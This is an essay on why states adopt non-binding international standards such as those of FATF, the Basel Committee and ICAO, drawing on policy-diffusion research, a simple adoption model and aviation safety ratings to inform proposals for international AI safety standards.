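# Why States Adopt International AI Safety Standards Without Formal Membership Obligations

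## What is a state doing when it adopts a standard it is not bound to adopt?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 without negotiating a treaty. Robert Trager (2026) notes in *Foreign Affairs* that a short paragraph in the summit declaration was enough. Within a year, the FATF had agreed on 40 Recommendations, which are still its standards in revised form.

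According to its anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), FATF began with 16 members: the seven summit countries, the European Commission, Australia and seven smaller European countries. It now has 40. FATF (2025) lists 38 member countries, including China, India and Brazil, and the other two members are the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Russia is still on the list, though FATF suspended its membership in February 2023.

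Most of the jurisdictions that have committed to FATF's standards are not FATF members. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 jurisdictions have committed "at the highest political level" to implementing the standards. (FATF's publications vary slightly on this number, and "jurisdiction" covers territories such as Hong Kong as well as states.) Roughly 165 of them are not among FATF's 38 member countries. Their governments have promised to rewrite parts of their banking, company and criminal law to match a text that other governments approved.

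International rules often spread when states adopt standards they are not bound to adopt. A standard-setting body is an international organisation or committee that writes rules for governments or firms to apply, usually without any power to impose them. A standard is a written rule specific enough that someone other than its author can check whether a government or firm meets it. Most such standards are soft law. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen's *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* applies that term to any norm, code, principle or guideline that lacks the enforceable character of hard law, even insurance requirements and laboratory procedures. When discussing the conduct of states, it is more useful to limit the term to written international rules that are not legally binding. An outsider is a state that does not belong to the body behind a standard.

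### Outsiders, members and treaty parties

People often say that a state "voluntarily" follows international standards when they have quite different legal situations in mind.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. The central bank governors of ten countries set it up in 1974, and it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors, according to the Polish financial regulator's page *International organizations*. Under its charter, the Committee has no formal supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. The charter also gives it the task of promoting its standards beyond the member countries, and countries outside the Committee widely implement them, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of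 Banking*. If one of these countries writes a Basel capital ratio into its banking law, its parliament could later repeal the rule without breaking a commitment to anyone abroad.

Unlike outsiders, FATF's member governments have committed, in the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), to endorse and fully implement the Recommendations and to let other members examine their compliance and publish the results. Paragraph 48 provides that the mandate is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so a member that falls short breaks a political promise, but no other member acquires a legal claim against it. FATF's plenary, its decision-making meeting, adopts standards by consensus, so a member can resist a rule before it becomes a standard. When that member later complies, it is partly following a rule it helped make, which makes its compliance less puzzling than an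 outsider's.

Most outsiders to FATF fall between these two positions. They belong to one of nine regional bodies, such as those for the Caribbean and West Africa, which are associate members of FATF. The regional bodies endorse the Recommendations, take part in drafting and attend even the closed sessions, but only FATF's own members sit in the plenary that adopts the text. A few outsiders now also attend in their own right, and FATF (2026) recorded Jamaica and Nigeria as guests at its June meeting. These governments therefore have some say in the standards and have made a political commitment to them, but they have no vote and no legal duty to comply. The German regulator BaFin wrote, on a page dated 2018, that the standards are soft law and that more than 170 countries recognise them as binding. Both statements can be true only if "binding" means something weaker than legally binding.

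However, some of what FATF asks for is also binding under other rules. In 2019, UN Security Council Resolution 2462 legally required states to criminalise all types of terrorist financing, which had first been a FATF principle. A government that passes such a law today is obeying the Security Council, so its behaviour is poor evidence about why states adopt soft law. Wallach and colleagues mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an older example of a text that began without binding force and helped lead to later obligations.

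Unlike the Basel standards, which are not binding, international aviation standards are usually read as binding on a state unless it gives notice that its practice differs. The Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states, nearly every state in the world. ICAO issues its technical standards as annexes to the convention. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the differences between the standard and its own practice.

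The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is also based on a treaty, concluded in 1948 and in force since 1958. It has more than 170 member states. Its main rules on ship safety and pollution are also treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on international bodies, attributes this partly to the fact that formal treaty commitments were easier to obtain at the end of the Second World War than they are now, when formal and informal organisations overlap and compete.

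States themselves do not belong to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental federation of national standards institutes, one from each of some 170 countries. Firms use its standards by choice, and governments sometimes cite them in regulations. However, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. ISO cannot enforce this requirement.

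Trager groups FATF with ICAO and IMO because all three judge whether governments regulate firms properly and leave the inspection of firms to others. That grouping seems fair for questions of institutional design, but it is less helpful for explaining why a state would adopt a rule without being obliged to. The direct evidence on that question comes from states outside Basel and FATF, and from governments that write ISO standards into regulation where no trade rule requires it. FATF's members also provide evidence, though it is somewhat weaker because they have a vote on the standards. The record of ICAO and IMO is relevant only by analogy, since it can show what moves a state to carry out rules it has already accepted.

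### From endorsement to implementation

"Adopting a standard" can mean anything from a minister's speech to a prosecution. The differences are easiest to see by following a single standard, such as FATF's rule on company ownership. Criminals commonly hide money behind shell companies whose real owners nobody can identify. FATF asks countries to ensure that their authorities can quickly learn from accurate, current records who really owns or controls a company.

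Endorsement is a government's public statement that it supports a standard, and it requires very little of the government. In FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), for example, ministers meeting in Washington in April committed to the "full, swift and effective implementation" of all the standards, including the ownership rule, but the commitment did not itself change any company register.

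A state adopts a standard by writing it into domestic law, regulation or official practice. This turns soft law into hard law, but only at the national level. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks' duties come from US statutes, regulations and sanctions, even when FATF's findings inform their assessment of risk. Similarly, a company that conceals its owner breaks the law only if the country where it is registered prohibits doing so.

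Implementation means applying and enforcing the adopted rule. Officials collect and check the ownership records, investigators use them, and companies that file false records pay a penalty.

In October 2024 FATF placed Côte d'Ivoire, which is not a member, on its grey list, a public list of jurisdictions with serious failings, and the government agreed to an action plan. Its reforms included better access to information on company ownership, stronger supervision of banks, and more investigations and prosecutions, as allAfrica reported in *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). In June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete, but assessors had to visit the country to verify that the reforms were working and could last before FATF removed it from the list on October 30. Côte d'Ivoire had no vote on all these decisions, which FATF's members make by consensus,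 according to a guide to the process by Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA, 2025). The case shows the order of the steps more clearly than the government's motive, since a government already on a public list is under pressure to act.

Many states adopt a standard without implementing it, which is paper compliance. FATF is unusually well placed to detect this because its assessors rate adoption and implementation separately. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, they first spend about four months checking whether the required laws exist, and then prepare an on-site visit to judge whether the system works. FATF (2022) pooled the results for the 120 jurisdictions that it and the regional bodies had assessed by the end of 2021. On company ownership, 52% had adequate laws and structures, but only 9% were substantially effective.

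The pattern extends beyond company ownership. Across all 40 Recommendations, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, which is a remarkable amount of legislation for a body that cannot compel any. Yet just 10% had effective systems of supervision, and FATF itself complained of a "tick box" approach. (It also described the 76% as having "implemented" the Recommendations, a use of the word that blurs the very distinction its assessors draw.)

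I would not read the gap between 52% and 9% as an exact measure of paper compliance.

FATF updated its ratings of a country's laws whenever the country passed new ones, but it took the ratings for effectiveness from the original assessments, some of them years old. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference in dates, and new laws also take time to produce results. Still, effectiveness would have to improve a great deal after the assessments to close a gap of that size, and more recent figures for poor countries are no better. In October 2026 FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low rating for effectiveness, as The Tribune reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

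Outsiders also do worse than members. In the 2022 figures, over 80% of FATF's members scored well on understanding and responding to the risks they face, compared with 19% of the countries that belong only to a regional body. Membership may not be the cause. FATF picks its members partly for the size of their economies and financial sectors, and in 2022 they accounted for about 85% of world GDP, so the comparison is largely between rich states and poorer ones with fewer trained officials. Whatever the cause, the number of states that have adopted a standard is a poor guide to how many apply it.

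### What counts as an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard is a written rule or method for assessing and limiting serious harm from AI systems. A declaration of principles is looser and states the values that AI ought to serve. Wallach and colleagues observe that the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles resemble other such lists but include "harmony" where the others include human rights. A government can endorse either value without changing its regulations, and an inspector could not test a model for harmony. A standard has to specify who must do what, to which systems, and how compliance would be checked. For example, "AI should be safe" is a principle, while a rule that an outside evaluator must test a model before release, by a stated method, for its ability to help make biological weapons would be a standard. Technical organisations such as ISO have begun to turn principles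 into standards of this kind, though not all their documents set requirements. ISO's 2020 report on trustworthiness in AI, for instance, surveys the subject.

Some AI standards address firms directly, and a state adopts one by requiring its firms to follow it. Others would address governments, as FATF's do. Trager proposes an international body to write standards for governments. These might require states to ban the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, to make developers accept third-party monitoring and evaluation, or to ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision and in a way that people can stop. Trager argues that adoption would be easy to verify without inspectors, because laws and executive orders are public. That is right, but implementation is harder to observe. To verify it, Trager would rely on data from the companies that supply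 computing power and on information-sharing agreements among leading developers.

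## When does adopting serve a state's own interest?

A government that adopts a standard must immediately find parliamentary time for the law, hire regulators who understand it, and deal with firms that complain or move to a country with looser rules. States outside the body that set the standard could decline to adopt it. Political scientists have been trying since the 1990s to explain why so many adopt anyway, mostly with evidence from banking, trade and taxation.

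### Matching the leading regulator, or undercutting it

Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, starts from the United States' outsized share of international finance. At the time, the American stock market accounted for nearly half of the world's stock market value, and about 85% of foreign exchange transactions involved the dollar. With a home market that large, American regulators could write rules to suit domestic needs and keep them whether or not other countries followed. Simmons therefore takes the American rule as given and asks how regulators elsewhere respond. Some rules give them a reason to match the United States, while others give them a reason to undercut it and attract the business that a strict rule drives out of New York.

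It also matters whether the response harms the leading centre. If it doesn't, the American government has little reason to try to change anyone's mind. Combining the two questions gives four situations, and Simmons illustrates each with a case from the 1980s and 1990s.

| | Other states' choices can seriously harm the leading centre | Other states' choices do it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Other states gain by matching | Bank capital: markets do most of the work, and an international body explains the rules and trains regulators | Company accounts: firms adopt the leader's rules to reach its investors, and international bodies matter little |
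| Other states gain nothing by matching, or gain by undercutting | Money laundering: rules spread only under political pressure, through a body that monitors and penalises | Sharing information on securities fraud: little agreement expected |

Bank capital shows why a regulator might want a stricter rule. Lenders cannot easily judge a foreign bank's finances, so they treat its regulation as a sign of its soundness. Once the main financial centres required banks to hold capital worth 8% of their risk-weighted assets, banks from countries that required less looked riskier. By 1994, all 129 countries surveyed by the Bank for International Settlements (the central banks' own bank, which hosts the Basel Committee) reported some capital requirement, and 92% reported a method like Basel's. Simmons acknowledges that these figures may be exaggerated. Some later adopters also had less choice than they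 would have had under market pressure alone. Indonesia moved to the 8% ratio after the Asian financial crisis, while it was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), at an estimated cost of nearly 15% of GDP. The IMF brought up the Basel standards with every Asian country that sought its help.

Money laundering standards create the opposite incentive. As more countries adopt them, those that still sell banking secrecy face fewer competitors and can charge more for it. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened the country's competitiveness, and in the mid-1990s the Seychelles offered immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved investments. The United States first tried to act alone, with a 1988 law that allowed the president to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American clearing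 system. But the US Treasury disliked the idea, officials feared retaliation against American banks, and the law had little effect. According to Simmons, this is why the United States and its allies needed FATF, a body that could monitor many countries at once and embarrass the reluctant ones.

The other two cases involved less conflict. Daimler-Benz, the German carmaker, reported a profit of DM615 million for 1993 under German accounting rules, but a loss of DM1.8 billion under the American rules it had to use to list its shares in New York. Many European firms accepted the American rules anyway, and Washington hardly needed an international body to persuade them. On securities fraud, Simmons expected little agreement, yet by the end of 1997 American regulators had signed more than ninety non-binding agreements to share information with foreign counterparts. Simmons admits underestimating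 how much it could hurt an American prosecution when a foreign regulator did not share information.

That concession exposes a weakness in the scheme. Simmons also admits that nobody can say in advance how much another country's choice will harm the leading centre, so an analyst has some freedom to classify a case after learning how it turned out. Simmons also picked the four cases to fit the four situations, so they illustrate the argument better than they test it. The distinction between matching and undercutting is more reliable, because one can often observe it beforehand in what firms ask of their governments, as with Liechtenstein's bankers, who were open about what they wanted.

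### Large markets and rival standards

Simmons's scheme has one leader, while Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* considers two. It attributes a state's influence over world regulation to the size of its internal market. In a 2007 Cato Unbound essay summarising the book, Drezner named the United States and the European Union as the only markets large enough to matter, and argued that agreement between them is necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Whether they agree depends on their adjustment costs, meaning what each would have to change at home. These costs are highest in industries that people and firms cannot easily leave, such as farming, because they lobby instead.

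Genetically modified crops are Drezner's example of failure. American and European rules differed from the start, farmers and biotechnology firms had a great deal invested in them, and neither side could get the other to change. The rest of the world split between the two sets of rules. In finance, by contrast, both powers wanted stricter standards after the crises of the 1990s, while banks in developing countries faced high costs in meeting them. Developing countries could have obstructed the standards in the large international financial institutions, which had a strong habit of deciding by consensus, so the great powers worked through small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum. Outsiders therefore adopt rules from bodies they do not belong to partly because powerful states chose those bodies for their small membership.

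Drezner's argument is more convincing about which standards spread than about what they achieve. The United States and the EU have both backed FATF's rule on company ownership for years, but few countries apply it well. Agreement between large markets was evidently not enough to make the rule effective, unless "effective" only means that laws get passed. Drezner himself describes many international rules as "sham standards", so loose that they have no real effect, as the legal scholar Kal Raustiala noted in a reply in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007). A government gives up almost nothing by adopting one of these, so its decision needs little explanation. Drezner's list of great powers is also out of date, because a current list would have to include China.

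### Four explanations of how policies spread

Researchers have also studied more broadly why governments copy one another. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, sorted the explanations into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. All four are forms of policy diffusion, in which one government's choice depends systematically on the earlier choices of others. Governments can also make similar choices by responding only to their own circumstances, as when two countries tighten their banking rules in the same year because both had a banking crisis.

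In coercion, a powerful state, or an organisation it influences, changes a weaker state's incentives until it adopts a policy. If coercion explains adoption, adopters should mostly be states that depend on the powerful one, and they should adopt only policies that it wants. Proving coercion also requires showing that the weaker state would otherwise have refused. This is hard, since some governments accept IMF loans because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

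Under competition, a government copies its rivals because it fears losing investment or export orders to them. Adoption should therefore follow the choices of countries that sell similar goods to the same customers, even if no great power takes an interest. Competition can loosen rules or tighten them, and Genschel and Plümper (1997), in *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation*, give an American example of each. US states must recognise one another's company charters, so they competed to offer companies the easiest terms, and Delaware won. California's strict limits on car emissions led other states to tighten theirs, because its market was too large for carmakers to give up.

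Governments learn when they revise their beliefs about what works after seeing results elsewhere. Learning is the only explanation that requires earlier success, so countries should adopt a policy after it has visibly worked abroad and hold back after it has failed. Under emulation, governments adopt what their peers or respected experts regard as proper, even without evidence that it works. The clearest sign of emulation is adoption by states that cannot carry the policy out. For example, many developing countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

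A group of scholars then tested all four explanations on the spread of free-market and democratic policies in the late twentieth century. In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of the resulting book, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and emulation, but much less for coercion or for learning in the strict sense. Developing countries signed investment treaties when countries with similar trading partners had signed them. After the United States cut its corporate tax rates in 1986, other rich countries made similar changes despite evidence that the reform would not work for them. Privatisation was more likely in countries with more American-trained economists. Governments cutting public employment heeded evidence that cuts helped growth and ignored evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

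This ranking does not transfer directly to safety standards. Most of the economic policies in the book benefited investors, who could often see the effect on their returns. None of them closely resembles a rule against money laundering, which a state profits by refusing to adopt. Simmons's earlier work found that political pressure was decisive in that case. Coercion probably matters more than the ranking implies for standards that states can gain by undercutting.

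States' reasons for adopting a policy can also change as it spreads. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, point out that late adopters are more likely to be emulating others, because a long list of earlier adopters signals that the policy is respectable. The motives of the first ten countries may therefore be a poor guide to why the next hundred adopt it.

### A simple model of the decision

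A small model can bring these pieces together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A state adopts a standard when

B + R + d·s·A > C

where

- B is the benefit it gets whatever other states do, such as protection at home and rules it need not write itself;
- R is the gain to its reputation;
- A is the value of its foreign dealings;
- s is the share of those dealings that lies with enforcing states;
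- d is the fraction of that share's value that it loses by staying out;
- C is the cost of adopting, including investment lost to laxer states.

The product d·s·A is the loss that a state avoids by adopting. The loss can come from conditional access, meaning a rule that lets goods, services or technology pass only to or from states that meet a standard. It can also come from market enforcement, when banks, investors or traders avoid a state because it falls short. Rearranging the inequality gives the adoption threshold, the share of a state's foreign dealings that must lie with enforcing states before adoption pays:

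s* = (C − B − R) / (d·A)

Suppose C is 10, B is 2, R is 1, A is 100 and d is 0.2. The threshold is then 7/20, or 0.35, so the state adopts if more than 35% of its foreign dealings are with enforcers. Doubling the penalty, so that d is 0.4, halves the threshold to 0.175. If d stays at 0.2 but technical help cuts the cost of adopting from 10 to 6, the threshold falls slightly further, to 0.15. If the cost falls below 3, the state adopts even without enforcement. A state with little foreign business has a much higher threshold, 0.875 if A is 40 and the other values are as first given. This matches Drezner's observation that the largest economies face little outside pressure to change their rules.

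The four explanations involve different terms. A coercing state deliberately raises d. Learning changes a government's estimate of B. Emulation works largely through R, though a government that copies its peers out of habit does not weigh these terms at all. Competition is harder to place because the fear of losing business to rivals can raise the cost of adopting a strict rule or of staying out.

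Adopting a standard can serve a state's interest and still leave it worse off than before the standard existed. The state in the example loses 12 by staying out if 60% of its dealings are with enforcers. If it adopts, it loses 10 and gains 3, a net loss of 7. It therefore adopts, although it would have preferred that nobody had written the standard. Simmons makes the same point about smaller financial centres, which often adjusted to American decisions only to avoid something worse.

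When states can profit by undercutting adopters, each new adopter raises the cost of adopting, because it leaves more business for states that remain outside. If this adds 8·s to the cost of 10, the threshold share of enforcers rises from 0.35 to about 0.58. If it adds 13·s or more, no share of enforcers is large enough to make adopting serve a state's own interest.

Luxembourg was in a similar position when the European Community tried to agree on a common tax on interest. As Genschel and Plümper recount, the European Commission proposed a rate of 15% in 1989. Luxembourg levied no such tax, and savings flowed there from neighbours that did. Belgium cut its rate from 25% to 10% to stem the outflow, at a cost of 0.9% of GDP in the first year. Germany introduced a 30% tax in 1993 and collected DM11 billion instead of the projected DM24 billion. Much of the money that fled went to Luxembourg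 and the German banks operating there. The other members had just agreed to let capital move freely, so they had little to threaten Luxembourg with, and d in the model was close to zero. Luxembourg and Britain opposed the common tax, and the proposal failed twice.

### How adoption can cascade

Each state that adopts and enforces a standard raises s for every other state. Imagine three states with thresholds of 25%, 40% and 55%, each accounting for 15% of every other state's foreign dealings. If enforcers elsewhere already account for 30%, the state with the lowest threshold adopts. The second state then has 45% of its dealings with enforcers, so it adopts too. That raises the third state's share to 60%, and it also adopts. If enforcers elsewhere account for ten percentage points less, none of the three adopts, because 20% is below even the lowest threshold.

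If enforcers start at 20% of each state's dealings, a joint promise by the three states to adopt the standard would not hold. Even if all three adopted together, only 50% of the most reluctant state's dealings would be with enforcers. That is below its 55% threshold, so it would have reason to drop out, and the other two would then drop out one after the other. Joint adoption works better when the states' thresholds are more alike. If all three had thresholds of 40%, none would adopt first, but if they adopted together, each would have 50% of its dealings with enforcers and no reason to leave.

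The bank capital standard spread in roughly this way among the central banks that negotiated it. In the mid-1980s they were deadlocked. Swiss banks held capital equal to about 7% of their assets and French banks less than 2%, and a government that raised its requirement alone would have handicapped its own banks. In July 1986 the US Federal Reserve approached the Bank of England privately, and six months later the two announced a common standard. Genschel and Plümper stress the implied threat that foreign banks might have to meet it to operate in New York or London. Japan, home to seven of the world's ten largest banks, joined next. The remaining members then had little choice and approved the final text in July 1988. Rating agencies began to use the standard to judge whether banks were sound, and countries outside the group adopted it, including Australia, Spain, Singapore and China.

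This history also shows that a standard's position in Simmons's table can change. Thin capital had been a competitive advantage, especially for Japanese banks, but it became a handicap once the main centres had agreed. This change in incentives does not fully explain why Japan accepted the standard. Japan was also in a serious trade dispute with the United States and did not want a second quarrel, and it obtained some changes to the text before accepting it.

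A similar tipping point appeared under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the refrigerant market open to non-signers shrank with each country that joined, until staying out was hardly practical. The treaty also provided for rich countries to help pay poorer countries' costs, which in the model lowers C. Because the treaty binds its parties, it is evidence about how a cascade works, not about soft law.

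### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that a state can fake adoption. Suppose that passing the law costs 2 and applying it costs another 8. A state that passes the law without applying it saves 8 but gives up 2 in protection at home. With 60% of its dealings among enforcers, it loses 12 if they find out. Leaving reputation aside, the state gains by faking if the chance of detection is below one half. Raising the penalty for staying out therefore leads more states to pass the law, but enforcement increases only if someone checks that they apply it.

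The cascade also depends on every adopter becoming an enforcer. If the state with the lowest threshold adopts the standard but keeps trading with everyone as before, the next state still has only 30% of its dealings with enforcers, and the cascade stops. Governments have reason to do this because turning away business is costly and other states can do it for them. As a remedy, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international body certify a state's regulation only if its laws also restrict trade with uncertified states.

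A government's decision also depends on who gains and who loses within the country. An industry that stands to lose heavily may have more influence than a public that gains a little. Ministers can misjudge the gains and losses too, and Gilardi and Wasserfallen note that governments often respond to competition they have imagined or exaggerated. The lessons they draw from other governments may be more about winning elections than about a policy's results. For example, when 65.4% of voters in the Swiss canton of Ticino approved a ban on burqas, which hardly anyone there wore except rich tourists, politicians in other cantons quickly proposed the same ban.

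Finally, the model assumes a single standard with a fixed text. Its drafters could attract more adopters by weakening it, until the cost and benefit of adopting both approach zero. Where large markets back rival standards, as with genetically modified crops, adopting one standard satisfies only the markets that enforce it. A state with the threshold of 0.35 that does 30% of its business with each of two camps would adopt a common standard, since enforcers would account for 60% of its business, but it would adopt neither rival standard, since each camp accounts for only 30%.

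## Do states adopt standards to keep access to foreign markets?

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the spread of California's car-emission limits to other American states, and argued that the same happens between countries. A firm that exports to a large market with strict rules has to redesign its products to sell there. It then gains if its own government adopts the same rules, because it can sell one version in both markets while competitors that sell only at home must pay to redesign theirs. Exporters therefore have a reason to lobby their own governments to adopt the foreign standard.

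The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the argument to the European Union and named the result in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) sets out five conditions that a market must meet before its rules spread without a treaty or a threat. The market must be too large for exporters to replace. Its government needs regulators with the expertise to write rules and the power to shut out firms that break them. The government must also want stricter rules than other governments do. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to consumers. Capital, by contrast, can leave, and a shipping company can register its ships under another flag. Finally, firms must find it easier or cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to make a different version for each market.

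The effect fails when a condition is missing. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted to EU rules. When all five conditions hold, Bradford expects firms to follow the rules of the stricter of two large markets, so that rival standards never become established. Drezner expected rival standards whenever great powers disagree, as happened with genetically modified crops. The two views can be reconciled, because a trader who can keep two kinds of grain apart can supply two markets with different rules.

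### When firms comply but governments do not legislate

Firms often follow a foreign rule even though their own country's law hasn't changed. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect, and uses "de jure" for cases where a foreign legislature copies the rule. Only the de jure effect is adoption by a state, and Bradford reports that it often does not occur. Many companies do business worldwide under EU rules on privacy, competition and food safety, while American law still differs on all three. Developers outside Europe can likewise obey the EU's AI Act whatever their own governments do. A government may have less reason to legislate once its largest firms comply, since the public already gets part of the benefit.

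When governments copy the rule, exporters have already adjusted to it, but firms that sell only at home have not, and they are the ones a new law would force to change. Bradford's argument that implementation happens on its own because firms have adjusted beforehand therefore seems too optimistic.

Governments also copy EU law for reasons that have little to do with market access. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) pointed out that EU rules are detailed, exist in many languages and can come with technical help. A country with few experienced regulators can copy them with little effort. In the model of adoption, this lowers the cost C without raising the penalty for staying out, so a foreign law that resembles an EU one is weak evidence of market pressure.

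In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) tested whether exports change governments' own rules. They graded the legal emission standards for new petrol cars in up to 147 developing countries, from 0 (weaker than the EU's Euro 1 standard) to 4 (equivalent to Euro 4). They then added up each country's exports of cars and car parts, giving more weight to destinations with stricter standards. Countries with more of these exports in 2003–2007 had stricter laws in 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the export measure raised the odds of a standard one grade stricter by 90.2%, which would raise a 20% chance to about 32%.

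Perkins and Neumayer also found the link with exports when they followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008, which controls for differences between countries that don't change over time. Foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 44.7% in the 2008 comparison but had no significant effect in the 1993 to 2008 analysis, possibly because the investment data were patchy.

This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns what governments wrote into law, but it does not show who persuaded them. Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge that governments may take cues from their main customers, or tighten rules to make their carmakers more competitive abroad. Individual cases fit the lobbying account better. In the 1980s Germany, along with carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the United States, pressed the European Community for stricter exhaust limits, partly because of public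 alarm about acid rain. India banned the import and production of certain chemicals after Germany, the leading buyer of its leather, set limits on them.

Exhaust limits apply to a finished product, which officials can test before it goes on sale. Perkins and Neumayer warn that their result may not extend to rules about how a factory operates, where the case for expecting a race to the bottom is stronger. Some of the rules Trager proposes for AI, such as strict supervision of systems that develop their successors, also govern how a product is made.

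### How trade law favours international standards

A government under pressure to match foreign rules may have several sets to choose from, and the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favours international standards. Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, including those close to completion. Technical regulations are mandatory rules about a product or how firms produce it. A government may depart from a standard that would not suit its aim, for example because of the country's climate or a fundamental technological problem.

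Article 2.5 gives governments another incentive to follow international standards. WTO judges presume that a regulation does not restrict trade unnecessarily if it follows the international standard and serves an aim such as safety. A government that writes its own rule does not get this presumption when another member complains.

Peru used Article 2.4 in 2002 against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. A voluntary international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as the fish's place of origin. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU, which therefore had to change its regulation even though the standard was voluntary.

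Not every international text has this advantage. In a 2012 dispute over the American "dolphin-safe" tuna label, the Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to all WTO members, and it refused to count a standard from a group that other countries could join only by invitation. Rules set by a small group of countries might therefore put outsiders under market pressure to comply without giving them legal protection for doing so. The agreement also covers only goods, so it does not settle whether states may restrict trade in AI services.

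### Aviation ratings and bans

A carmaker can meet a foreign standard whatever its government does, but an airline's access to the United States and the EU depends partly on how well its home country regulates aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign governments since the early 1990s. It compares a country's aviation law, inspectors, licensing and surveillance with ICAO's standards, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The procedure resembles jurisdictional certification, except that a national regulator makes the finding.

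A first assessment begins after a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States or to carry an American airline's flight code. The FAA presents its findings, the foreign authority can show what it has corrected, and the two sides sign a record of any unresolved problems. The FAA then rates the country Category 1 if it meets the standards or Category 2 if it does not. According to Air Freight News, airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American routes but may not open new ones or carry American airlines' codes. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA now freezes routes and code-sharing at current levels as soon as it notifies a government of a reassessment, before any downgrade.

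The EU's penalty is harsher. Airlines on the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* may not fly to, from or over EU territory, and the Commission can list every airline from a country whose aviation authority cannot oversee them. It lists some airlines that have never flown to Europe, to warn travellers. The Commission, too, applies ICAO's standards rather than the EU's own, which are sometimes stricter, as EUbusiness notes. So neither regulator is exporting its own rules in the way Bradford describes.

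Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, compared six countries that the FAA had downgraded with twelve others between 1994 and 2018. They estimated that a downgrade cut air passengers by 22.7%, and used the result to simulate a loss for Malaysia of 0.06% of GDP and about 2,500 jobs. The passenger estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from a fall of about 42% to a rise of about 3%. It also looks too large for a penalty that lets existing flights continue. European bans may account for part of it, since Sarmidi and colleagues report that the EU also banned airlines from several of the downgraded countries, including Indonesia and the Philippines.

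The Philippine case helps separate the effects of the two penalties. *The impact of government failure on tourism in the Philippines* (Manuela and de Vera, 2015) used monthly data to study the American downgrade of 2008 and the European ban of 2010. According to Sarmidi and colleagues' summary of the results, the downgrade had little effect on aviation, while the ban reduced tourist arrivals, spending and length of stay. The country lost about $450 million a year between 2008 and 2012, or 16% of its average tourism receipts.

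Mexico had more to lose from an American downgrade because so many of its international passengers travel to the United States. After the second downgrade, in 2021, Mexican airlines lost up to 2.3 million passengers, some of them to American carriers, according to AirInsight. Aviación al Día's *Mexican airlines lost US$460 million* (2022) reports that Mexican carriers' share of international traffic fell from 31.8% in 2019 to 24.6% in early 2022. The pandemic and the loss of the airline Interjet in 2020 account for some of that fall. By contrast, no Thai airline was flying to the United States when the FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015, as Business Traveller's *FAA downgrades Thailand's safety rating* (2015) reported, and the greater worry was that Europe might follow.

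Recovery times vary widely. Mexico repaired its first downgrade in four months, AirInsight reports. Costa Rica, downgraded in May 2019, recovered its rating after a review in January 2021. The Philippines was still in Category 2 in January 2014, about six years after its downgrade, according to the Centre for Aviation's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India’s aviation safety oversight*. Bangladesh was also in Category 2 then, and had the same rating in April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). Some airlines also stay on the EU list for many years. Indonesia's were on it from 2007 until 2018, and left after ICAO had raised the country's safety rank from 151st to 55th, according to Airport Technology's *Flight risk*. Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off only in June 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety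 List* (2026), twenty years after the first list.

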